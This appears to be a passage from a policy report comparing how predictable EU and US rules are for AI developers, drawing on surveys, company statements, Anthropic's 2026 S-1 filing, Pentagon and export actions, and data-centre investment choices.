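Meta and Anthropic were further behind. Meta's assistant, Muse, had been out since 8 September and Anthropic's Claude Duet had been in preview since 21 October, but neither had reached European consumers by early December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Duet's absence is weak evidence of a legal problem, because companies often limit previews to a few markets. Europeans had already waited almost three months for Muse, longer than the EU waited for Dots or the Claude 3 Opus app.

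## Surveys and company statements: what firms say about uncertainty

European companies cite uncertainty as an obstacle more often than they cite regulation. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, collected answers for its *EIB Investment Survey 2025* in mid-2025 with the polling company Ipsos. The survey covers about 13,000 firms in all 27 member states, plus a sample in the United States. Interviewers asked each firm about its investment in the last financial year and had it rate a list of possible obstacles as major, minor or none.

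| Obstacle to investment | EU, major or minor | US, major or minor | EU, major | US, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the future | 83% | 68% | 47% | 27% |
| Availability of skilled staff | 79% | 81% | 52% | 38% |
| Energy costs | 75% | 62% | 41% | 12% |
| Business regulations | 69% | 59% | 34% | 22% |

No item on this list measures unpredictable regulation specifically. "Uncertainty about the future" includes tariffs, wars and weak demand as well as law, and "business regulations" covers any objection to a rule. A firm that finds a rule expensive would therefore give the same answer as one that can't work out what the rule means.

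The national figures suggest that firms were mostly not thinking of EU regulations. In Greece, 89% of firms called business regulations an obstacle, but in Denmark only 36% did, although EU regulations bind both countries equally. National laws, the way authorities apply EU law, and local attitudes must explain most of that gap. In countries where more firms complain about regulation, more also tend to complain about uncertainty (the correlation across the 27 member states is about 0.6). Regulation may be causing the uncertainty, or firms in some countries may be more pessimistic in general.

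The survey has better questions about cost and fragmentation. The pay of staff who deal with compliance comes to about 1.1% of turnover for the average EU firm, 1.8% for small and medium-sized firms and 0.4% for large ones. Among exporters, 62% said their main product had to meet different requirements in different member states. The European Investment Bank elsewhere describes these firms as having difficulty exporting because of fragmented rules, but they were asked only whether requirements differed. Fragmentation is also distinct from uncertainty, since a company can find the rules predictable even if they differ across all 27 member states.

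### Small technology firms

A survey by the App Association, a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple, is more directly relevant to AI. Jones (2025) reported the results in an October article for Semafor, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. The Europeans were also less confident than the Americans that they could comply with new laws.

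The United States had no broad federal AI law, but 44% of its small firms reported delays. If any developed country would have roughly the same rate, European rules account for only about 16 points of the European figure. Most of the AI Act did not yet apply at the time of the survey, so older laws such as the GDPR probably caused many of the delays.

The questions about delays and lost features measure the effects of rules on products, and those effects could come from strictness, cost or confusion. Only the question about confidence has much to do with predictability, and even there a firm may understand a rule but doubt that it can afford to comply. Semafor's account gives neither the number of companies nor the exact wording, and the survey's sponsor campaigns on these laws. The 2019 survey of German app developers did separate these complaints, and developers cited administrative burdens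 more than twice as often as unfamiliarity with the details of the law.

A survey of frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen respondents, too few for percentages to mean much. But these companies publish a lot about regulation, and some of their statements can be compared with what they did next.

### The 2024 open letter

The heads of Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and SAP were among the signatories of *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, a letter published in September 2024. Although the AI Act had entered into force seven weeks earlier, their specific complaint was that interventions by data protection authorities had left companies unsure which data they could use to train AI models. They asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would let developers use European data.

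This complaint about enforcement predictability was accurate, since no EU-wide answer existed yet. But the signatories wanted a particular answer as well as a quick one, and Meta, which had paused its training plan that June, had a product at stake.

Meta's later conduct partly supports the letter. Meta started training on Europeans' public posts five months after the European Data Protection Board gave its opinion in December 2024, which suggests that uncertainty had been a real obstacle and not just an excuse. However, Meta withheld Llama 4 from Europe in April 2025, the same month it announced that training would go ahead. Either the Board's opinion had not removed the uncertainty that mattered for that model, or uncertainty was not the main reason for withholding it.

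### Signing the Code of Practice

In July 2025 every frontier developer had to decide whether to sign the AI Act's Code of Practice. By 22 July Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had said they would sign, and Meta had said it would not, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Google and xAI announced their decisions at the end of the month.

| Developer | Decision | What it said |
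|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code promotes transparency, safety and accountability, and its safety standards are flexible |
| OpenAI | Signed | It wants Europeans to have capable and secure models, but Europe should now put more effort into building than into regulating |
| Mistral | Signed | Little in public about its reasons |
| Google | Signed | It hopes the Code will help Europeans get good AI tools, but worries about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
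| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | It supports AI safety, but the copyright rules go too far and other parts harm innovation |
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainties and goes far beyond the AI Act |

The companies' complaints about the Code were not enough to predict which of them would sign it. Google, xAI and Meta all thought parts of it were too demanding, but Google signed all of it, xAI signed one of its three chapters and Meta signed none. Mistral had joined the chief executives' request for a pause only days before it agreed to sign.

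Meta's argument about legal uncertainty is hard to accept as it stands, because refusing to sign the Code made both the company's obligations and their enforcement less predictable. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, whose wording is much vaguer than the Code's, and the Commission had warned that non-signatories might face more requests for information.

A stronger version of the argument is that, if the Code does go beyond the Act, a signatory can't be sure what happens when it breaks a commitment that the law does not require. Some commitments also fit downloadable models badly, because once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use every copy or recall the copies. Meta was then the largest American publisher of such models. A company in that position might reasonably prefer a vague duty it can argue about to a precise one it expects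 to break. But that is an objection to strictness rather than uncertainty, and Meta seems to have accepted less predictability in return for more freedom.

The signatories' stated reasons also deserve some skepticism. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced values it had long championed. But the Code's safety chapter drew on frameworks like the one Anthropic already had, so signing required less new work from Anthropic than from a company without one, and the chapter made rivals do similar work. PPC Land, a trade publication, linked the decision to keeping access to the European market. Market access can be only part of the explanation, because the Code is voluntary and Meta kept its access without signing. A signatory mainly gained an easier way to show compliance and friendlier treatment from the AI Office in the first year.

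The choice has had no obvious effect on releases so far. Meta's public models reached the EU as promptly in early 2026 as those of the three signatories in the GovAI data. Personal assistants also show no difference between signatories and non-signatories, since neither Anthropic's nor Meta's was available in Europe in early December.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

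Some of these risks concern overly strict rules. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic tells investors that tighter rules in the United States and other Western jurisdictions could help competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. That warning extends to laws like the AI Act and the GDPR, but it would apply equally to a law with firm dates.

The warnings about sudden government action draw on events in Washington. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, describes two episodes from this year:

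- In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.
- In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warns that something similar could happen again.

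The first dispute is unsettled. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The American episodes are a useful comparison for EU law. Anthropic knew two years in advance when the Commission could begin to fine it under the AI Act, and by early December the Commission had not restricted any model. An American export decision, by contrast, cut off access to two of Anthropic's models everywhere, including Europe. The EU can act suddenly too, as Italy did against ChatGPT in 2023, but a developer looking for predictable treatment would not obviously choose the United States.

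Anthropic also describes political risks that stem from its own policy positions and disclosures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports the company's concern that its position on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says that the regulation it campaigns for could increase its own compliance burden and slow its growth. In another, Anthropic says that regulators "have and could continue to use" its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors face.

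### Why legal liability matters

The legal duty in such a filing is a little narrower than telling the whole truth, which Lansing writes that companies must do. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a false statement of a material fact or omits one that they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. Liability applies to the text in force when the registration takes effect, so Anthropic can still correct the October version.

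A company takes much less legal risk when it lobbies than when it sells shares. An investor who loses money can sometimes sue a listed company over a misleading blog post, but an opinion that a law is unclear or harmful will rarely support a case. A company lobbying Brussels also gains by making a rule sound damaging, since legislators may soften it. When it sells shares, it wants investors to think the rule is manageable, and it mentions the danger because its lawyers insist.

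But the same liability encourages companies to list every risk. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk that later comes true, while including one that never does adds only a few lines. American courts also give some protection to companies whose forecasts came with specific warnings. The SEC discourages generic risks and requires a short summary if the risk section runs over 15 pages, but Anthropic's section is six times that long. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises the filing for including little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate, but he thinks the important parts still deserve attention.

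The number of pages a company spends on a risk is therefore a poor guide to how much the risk worries it, and the wording is a better one. A company cannot safely write that something "could" happen when it already has, so statements about the past are more informative than warnings about the future. Almost any company could write "Regulators could scrutinise us", but Anthropic's statement that regulators have used its disclosures against it is a factual claim that a court could test. That statement is also consistent with events in Europe, where the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after both had disclosed incidents involving their own models.

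Other AI companies may copy the format, and the title of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that they will. Once several developers have filed, readers can compare the filings. A risk that only one company describes in detail will be more informative than one that all of them list.

### From stated concerns to behaviour

Most companies that call uncertainty an obstacle invest anyway. In the European Investment Bank's survey, 86% of EU firms had invested and 83% called uncertainty an obstacle, so at least 69% did both. They might have invested more had they been less uncertain, but the question doesn't measure how much more. Similarly, Anthropic lists 94 pages of risks but has computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

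A company's statement can be a poor forecast even when the company is legally liable for it. In its annual report for 2021, Meta warned investors that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it had no legal way to send Europeans' data to the United States. Newspapers reported this as a threat to leave, which Meta denied. In May 2023 the Irish data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend the transfers and fined it €1.2 billion under the GDPR. Two months later, before the suspension took effect, the EU and the United States put a new data agreement in place, and Facebook and Instagram stayed in Europe. The warning was true as written because its condition was never met, but an investor who read it as a prediction that Meta would leave would have been wrong.

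A complaint is more convincing when the company acts differently only where the law it blames applies. Apple's delay of Siri AI meets this standard because it affects only the devices covered by the DMA. Meta's 2024 complaint partly meets it, since Meta resumed training sooner in Britain. Meta's complaint about the Code does not, because refusing to sign made the company's duties less clear.

Public statements probably exaggerate how much uncertainty restrains frontier developers and understate how much it restrains other companies. Large developers employ people to voice their complaints, while a small company that drops a product because it can't tell whether the product is legal has no reason to announce the decision. If that company closes, later surveys will miss it too.

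## Investment decisions: where developers built, and the case for moving to Europe

A six-year computing contract is better evidence of what a developer wants than an open letter, because the developer pays for its mistakes. In 2026 several European politicians argued that more of these commitments should come to Europe. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Companies can see EU rules coming years before they apply.
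- The US government can act against a developer overnight.
- Investments that last for years need foreseeable rules.
- Frontier developers should therefore put more of their offices and computing power in Europe.

Few people make the whole argument, but Commissioner Brunner made the part about EU rules in his April interview with Axios. He conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible but said it offers certainty, while companies in the United States face a patchwork of state laws. He added that Europe could learn from American flexibility. He did not mention sudden action by the US government.

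In June, after US curbs on AI access, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in Europe. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and suitable values, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He did not specify whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or just an arrangement for storing data, as The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) points out.

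Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a more limited case. His March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* lists "regulatory predictability" among the strengths of America's allies. But he thinks a frontier developer cannot move to Europe, and wants only "a sizeable minority" of American developers' computing power and business to be in allied democracies.

### How much notice Washington gave

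The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these limits, and it refused. He signed a formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the company received notice by email the next day. Two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

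Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations, made under different laws, and got opposite results. A California judge struck one down in August, partly because the Pentagon had kept seeking work with a company it called a danger, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. In September a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections, and that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive.

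That ruling makes American policy harder to predict for other developers too. The dissenting judge warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association, also thinks the decision increases uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). But the ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case.

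The export directive in June gave even less notice. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the same day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites reports of a ninety-minute ultimatum. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by the time an Anthropic employee appeared before a European Parliament committee on 14 July.

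The United States is more predictable than it looks from these two cases alone, because some American rules come with plenty of notice. New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, became law in December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027. Colorado gave companies 20 months to prepare for its 2024 law on high-risk AI, then postponed it, much as the EU did with its own high-risk duties.

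A US rule on chip exports shows that a long notice period doesn't guarantee a rule will ever apply. The Biden administration published it in January 2025 and gave companies four months to comply. The rule would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including 17 of the 27 EU member states. American companies that wanted a general permit to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Any developer that had changed its plans for European data centres to fit the caps would have done so unnecessarily.

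| Measure | Companies could read it | Applied from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | 4 March 2026 | At once | None, after a three-day ultimatum |
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | The same day | Reportedly 90 minutes |
| US chip export rule | January 2025 | Never (due in May 2025) | 4 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
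| Italy's order against ChatGPT | March 2023 | At once | None |
| AI Act duties for GPAI models | July 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 12 months |

US and European legislatures gave developers about a year between the final text and the application date, but executive authorities in both places gave almost no notice. The main difference is that the US government used its emergency powers against a frontier developer twice in four months, while Italy's immediate orders against ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025 came almost two years apart. The US government can also do far more damage, as it showed when its June directive took two models offline worldwide.

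US state laws add to the uncertainty, as Brunner said. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so a developer preparing for the RAISE Act had to consider both what New York required and whether the law would survive. The EU doesn't have this problem, because its regulations override national law. But it doesn't always keep to its own dates. The AI Omnibus moved the high-risk deadlines less than a week before the first of them.

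### What a European address would change

Moving servers to Europe would not have kept Fable 5 online for Europeans in June. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, so Anthropic would have had to cut off a customer in Lyon even if the model had been running in Paris.

Christakis thinks the government probably singled out foreigners only because of the legal tool it had. It reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. He found no clear power to order that, whereas export controls let officials restrict foreigners' access immediately. If he is right, the US government's fastest legal way to restrict a model applies to the customers a European data centre would serve.

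Moving the whole company would help more, but the company would still depend on American chips and, for several years, American data centres. Leicht expected the US government to restrict a departing developer's access to both. Three months after his essay, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, although the company had not tried to leave. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, agrees that legal stability is an advantage for Europe but notes that a government needs to control only one critical link to keep its influence over a company.

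EU law wouldn't have settled the dispute with the Pentagon either, because the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

Europe's advantage is clearer in its process for withdrawing an unsafe commercial model. Anthropic accepted in June that governments should be able to block such models but wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Act comes fairly close to that. The Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue with the developer before ordering a withdrawal, and its order would apply only in the EU. But nobody has tested the process in an emergency, and Christakis thinks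 European authorities would also have faced pressure to act after a credible warning like the one in June.

A company doesn't have to move to Europe to benefit from that process, because the AI Act applies to any model it offers there, wherever its servers are.

### Where Anthropic built

Anthropic announced its largest construction plan before its dispute with the Pentagon. It committed $50 billion to data centres in Texas and New York, with the first sites due to open during 2026 (Anthropic, 2025). A British company, Fluidstack, is building them. ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Plans to Invest $50 Billion in US Data Centers* reports that Anthropic chose Fluidstack because it could deliver gigawatts of power. Anthropic also said the project would advance the goals of the Trump administration's AI plan. That suggests Anthropic wanted goodwill in Washington, but it is little evidence of whether the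 company found American rules predictable.

The contracts Anthropic signed afterwards are a better test. On 10 April, five weeks after the Pentagon's notice, it agreed a multi-year deal with CoreWeave for capacity in American data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Later in the year, after the export directive, it reportedly agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia. The landlord, Nscale, is again British, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Nscale told ITPro that it could not confirm the reported terms.

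The availability of power and chips explains the West Virginia deal well. The campus will have 1.3 gigawatts of capacity on site. Schulz reports in *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client* that Microsoft had planned to take all of it before that deal fell through over the summer, which left a large block available to Anthropic. The building is due to open in late 2027 with Nvidia's next generation of chips. The state's governor credited his policies for attracting AI companies. Those policies may have helped Nscale develop the site, but they could not protect a tenant from a federal export order.

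The price of electricity probably mattered less than its availability. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that power in the EU can cost two or three times what it does in the United States and China. If the American price is $50 a megawatt-hour, electricity for a 460-megawatt site running all year would cost about $200 million. Tripling the price would add $400 million, or about 5% of the $7.5 billion a year that Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay. A developer in a hurry might pay that much more to get the capacity a year earlier.

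A similar calculation suggests why a developer might accept political risk in exchange for speed. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the US government makes an American data centre unusable for a month. Over six years, the expected loss is 18 days of use. If a European site took two years longer to get power, the developer would lose 730 days. Even a month-long shutdown every year would add up to only six months. The calculation leaves out customers permanently lost after a sudden outage, but it also ignores the US government's ability to disrupt the European site.

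Anthropic's choices therefore show only that its doubts about the US government's predictability mattered less than power, chips and speed. It also had little choice, because almost nobody in Europe could have offered 460 megawatts of the newest chips by the end of 2027.

Anthropic did diversify a little. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* lists a $10 billion data centre contract in Norway among Anthropic's recent deals. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts its computing deals at more than fifty times that. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, so a developer would not go there to escape EU privacy law. Its plentiful hydropower is a likelier attraction.

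### OpenAI's pause in Britain

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project it had announced with Nscale and Nvidia the previous September. It said it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI thus publicly named regulation as a reason for the delay, but the project was in Britain, so neither the AI Act nor the EU's slow procedure was to blame.

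The rule in question was about copyright. The British government had planned an exemption that would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission, but musicians and other artists protested. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that in late March the government adopted a holding position that kept the exemption out of the law. OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks later.

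OpenAI's explanation fits the timing but not the purpose of the project. Nscale had described Stargate UK as a way to deploy OpenAI's technology in Britain, and a rule about training should matter much less to a site that mainly runs trained models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory excuse "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons.

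Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, thought the concerns about copyright and energy were real but did not fully explain the pause. He pointed to OpenAI's planned stock market listing, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how soon AI would pay off, and suggested that the company might also be putting pressure on the government. Bloomberg Law linked the pause to OpenAI's effort to control spending before the listing.

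OpenAI had little to lose by waiting. It had agreed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. The only site Nscale had named had about 35 megawatts of capacity, less than a tenth of Anthropic's share of the West Virginia campus, and nobody had applied for planning permission to expand it. When a company has committed so little, even a modest doubt about copyright or electricity prices can justify a delay.

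Capital was probably the main reason for the pause, followed by energy and then copyright. This ranking is a judgement, because OpenAI named energy and regulation in the same sentence and has not said which mattered more. Under any ranking, the pause offers little support for the idea that Europe is a safe haven. British copyright policy had been public for more than a year and was still unsettled when OpenAI had to decide.

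### Offices and computing inside the EU

EU law has attracted some investment, mostly in offices. Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September. In February 2024 its Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data, which made the Irish authority its lead regulator under the GDPR. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. An office in Dublin makes enforcement easier to predict because a developer deals mainly with one regulator.

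Regulation is a weaker explanation for the offices both companies later opened in Paris and Munich. Those cities are close to large customers and skilled engineers, but having an office there does not improve either company's position under the GDPR.

Demand for local data storage also brings some computing to Europe. OpenAI has let European business customers store their data in Europe since February 2025. The GDPR does not generally require this, but it restricts transfers to other countries, and many customers prefer not to depend on the legal agreements behind those transfers. Running models for these customers requires much less capacity in Europe than training new models there would.

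Google is the main exception among the American developers, because it builds its own data centres in the EU. In autumn 2025 it announced €5 billion of investment in Belgium over two years and €5.5 billion in Germany by 2029. It made these plans before the 2026 disputes in Washington, and its cloud business needs sites near European customers regardless of EU law. Google has faced as many EU investigations and fines as almost any company, so strict and sometimes unclear rules evidently did not keep it from building.

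Mistral's investments are harder to interpret because it is based in Paris. McNeil reports that it runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres on its campus there. It is also a confirmed customer of a planned one-gigawatt site in France that will run on nuclear power, according to a list of Fluidstack's projects by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Fluidstack is building for Anthropic in Texas and for Mistral in France, which suggests that abundant electricity can attract the same builder to either legal system.

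### Leicht's case for gradual diversification

Leicht's main objection to relocation is that a frontier developer depends on the computing power it has already secured. He counts about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online for Anthropic alone, while Europe's entire public network of AI computers had roughly 57,000 processors. Even if allied governments had started building for Anthropic the day he wrote, he thinks their sites would have opened far later than the American ones already under construction. Anthropic believes the next few years will be decisive, so it would not accept such a delay.

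His other objection is that the United States has deeper financial markets, and that Anthropic wanted to be the first large AI company to list there. Moving would have required it to reassure investors and prepare a listing from scratch while OpenAI went first. Anthropic's filing with the American markets regulator in October 2026 is consistent with this.

Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, raised similar doubts when a Social Democratic politician proposed bringing Anthropic to Berlin, Paris or Munich. He told Deutsche Welle in March that Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors and that a move might endanger its contracts and finances. He thought a joint research lab in Europe was more realistic.

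Leicht also warned against making the offer in public, arguing that Anthropic would have to refuse it loudly to avoid further retaliation in Washington, which would make quieter cooperation harder. Austria released its letter anyway, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. When the company sent a member of its technical staff to the July hearing instead of its head of public policy, a Dutch member of Parliament concluded that Anthropic didn't care about Europe.

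He would rather have allied governments ask developers what would persuade them to expand, and then pool what they can offer. His list includes:

- long-term government contracts, including for national security work
- money from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and large established companies
- preferred access to chipmaking equipment and to manufacturers that could use AI
- permission to train on copyrighted and personal data at least as freely as in America
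- quick permits for data centres and for their own gas or nuclear power
- competitive corporate taxes.

This list is mostly about money, power and lenient rules. Leicht praises regulatory predictability but does not expect it to attract developers by itself. His proposal on training data would even require the EU to change some of its most settled laws, and developers that relied on the change would have to trust a later Parliament not to reverse it.

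The interests of host countries also conflict with the needs of developers. Leicht argues that data centres would give allied governments leverage, because they could switch off part of the world's computing power or hold a company to its contracts. A developer would therefore gain protection against Washington by giving another government the power to interrupt its service. Leicht replies that this risk exists wherever a data centre is built, and that spreading the risk is safer.

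That reply is persuasive for a modest share of a developer's computing. Operating under a second legal system can protect a company against local shocks, such as a court order, a grid failure or a new state law, but much less against export controls, which apply to the company and its chips wherever they are. The gradual approach is also easier to reverse than relocation, so a developer could stop if European rules changed for the worse.

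### Gigafactories and faster permits

The EU is using public money to address its shortage of computing power. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips. The Commission expects the sites to cost about €30 billion, with private investors providing two thirds.

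Much of the money is uncertain. Open Future found that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Further EU funding depends on its next long-term budget. The total is also small by the standards of frontier developers. At the exchange rate McNeil used, €30 billion is about $34 billion, less than Anthropic's reported contract for part of one American campus.

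The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has already slipped. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* lists bids as due on 12 November, with awards in early 2027 and construction starting later that year. The organisers extended the deadline on 5 November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. According to european.cloud (2026), the first sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. That makes an opening before the second half of 2028 unlikely.

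The gigafactories would not necessarily make Europe independent of Washington either. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still come from America. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but an American export rule could prevent those companies from delivering.

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The Act aims to triple EU data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) puts the investment needed at about €200 billion, most of it private. It also describes the proposal's simpler permits and priority grid connections for projects that meet sustainability criteria.

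Each member state would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force, according to *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception*. Authorities would prepare the planning and environmental work for these zones in advance and prefer land already used by industry. A developer should be able to get all its permits there within 12 months. The law firm Arthur Cox says the target elsewhere is less than 18 months by 2030.

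These limits would help developers more than a clearer AI Act would, because planning and energy rules affect data centres most. But they would solve only part of the problem, because a data centre with a permit still can't operate until the grid operator connects it.

The proposal must first go through the ordinary procedure. If Parliament and the Council take 23.5 months, the median for the six large digital laws, they would adopt it in May 2028. Member states would then designate their zones around the end of 2028, and the first developers to apply would have permits by the end of 2029. Until then, the proposal could delay some projects, because a company without an urgent need for capacity has a reason to wait for the faster process.

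Another part of the proposal would make Europe less attractive to American developers. It would create four levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services sold to public bodies, and governments would decide which level each use requires. The two highest levels would exclude companies under foreign control, with limited exceptions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). Leicht wants allies to offer American developers this kind of public contract, including for security work, in exchange for building in Europe. But under the proposal, an American developer could build a data centre in the EU and still be unable to sell its cloud services for the most sensitive government work.
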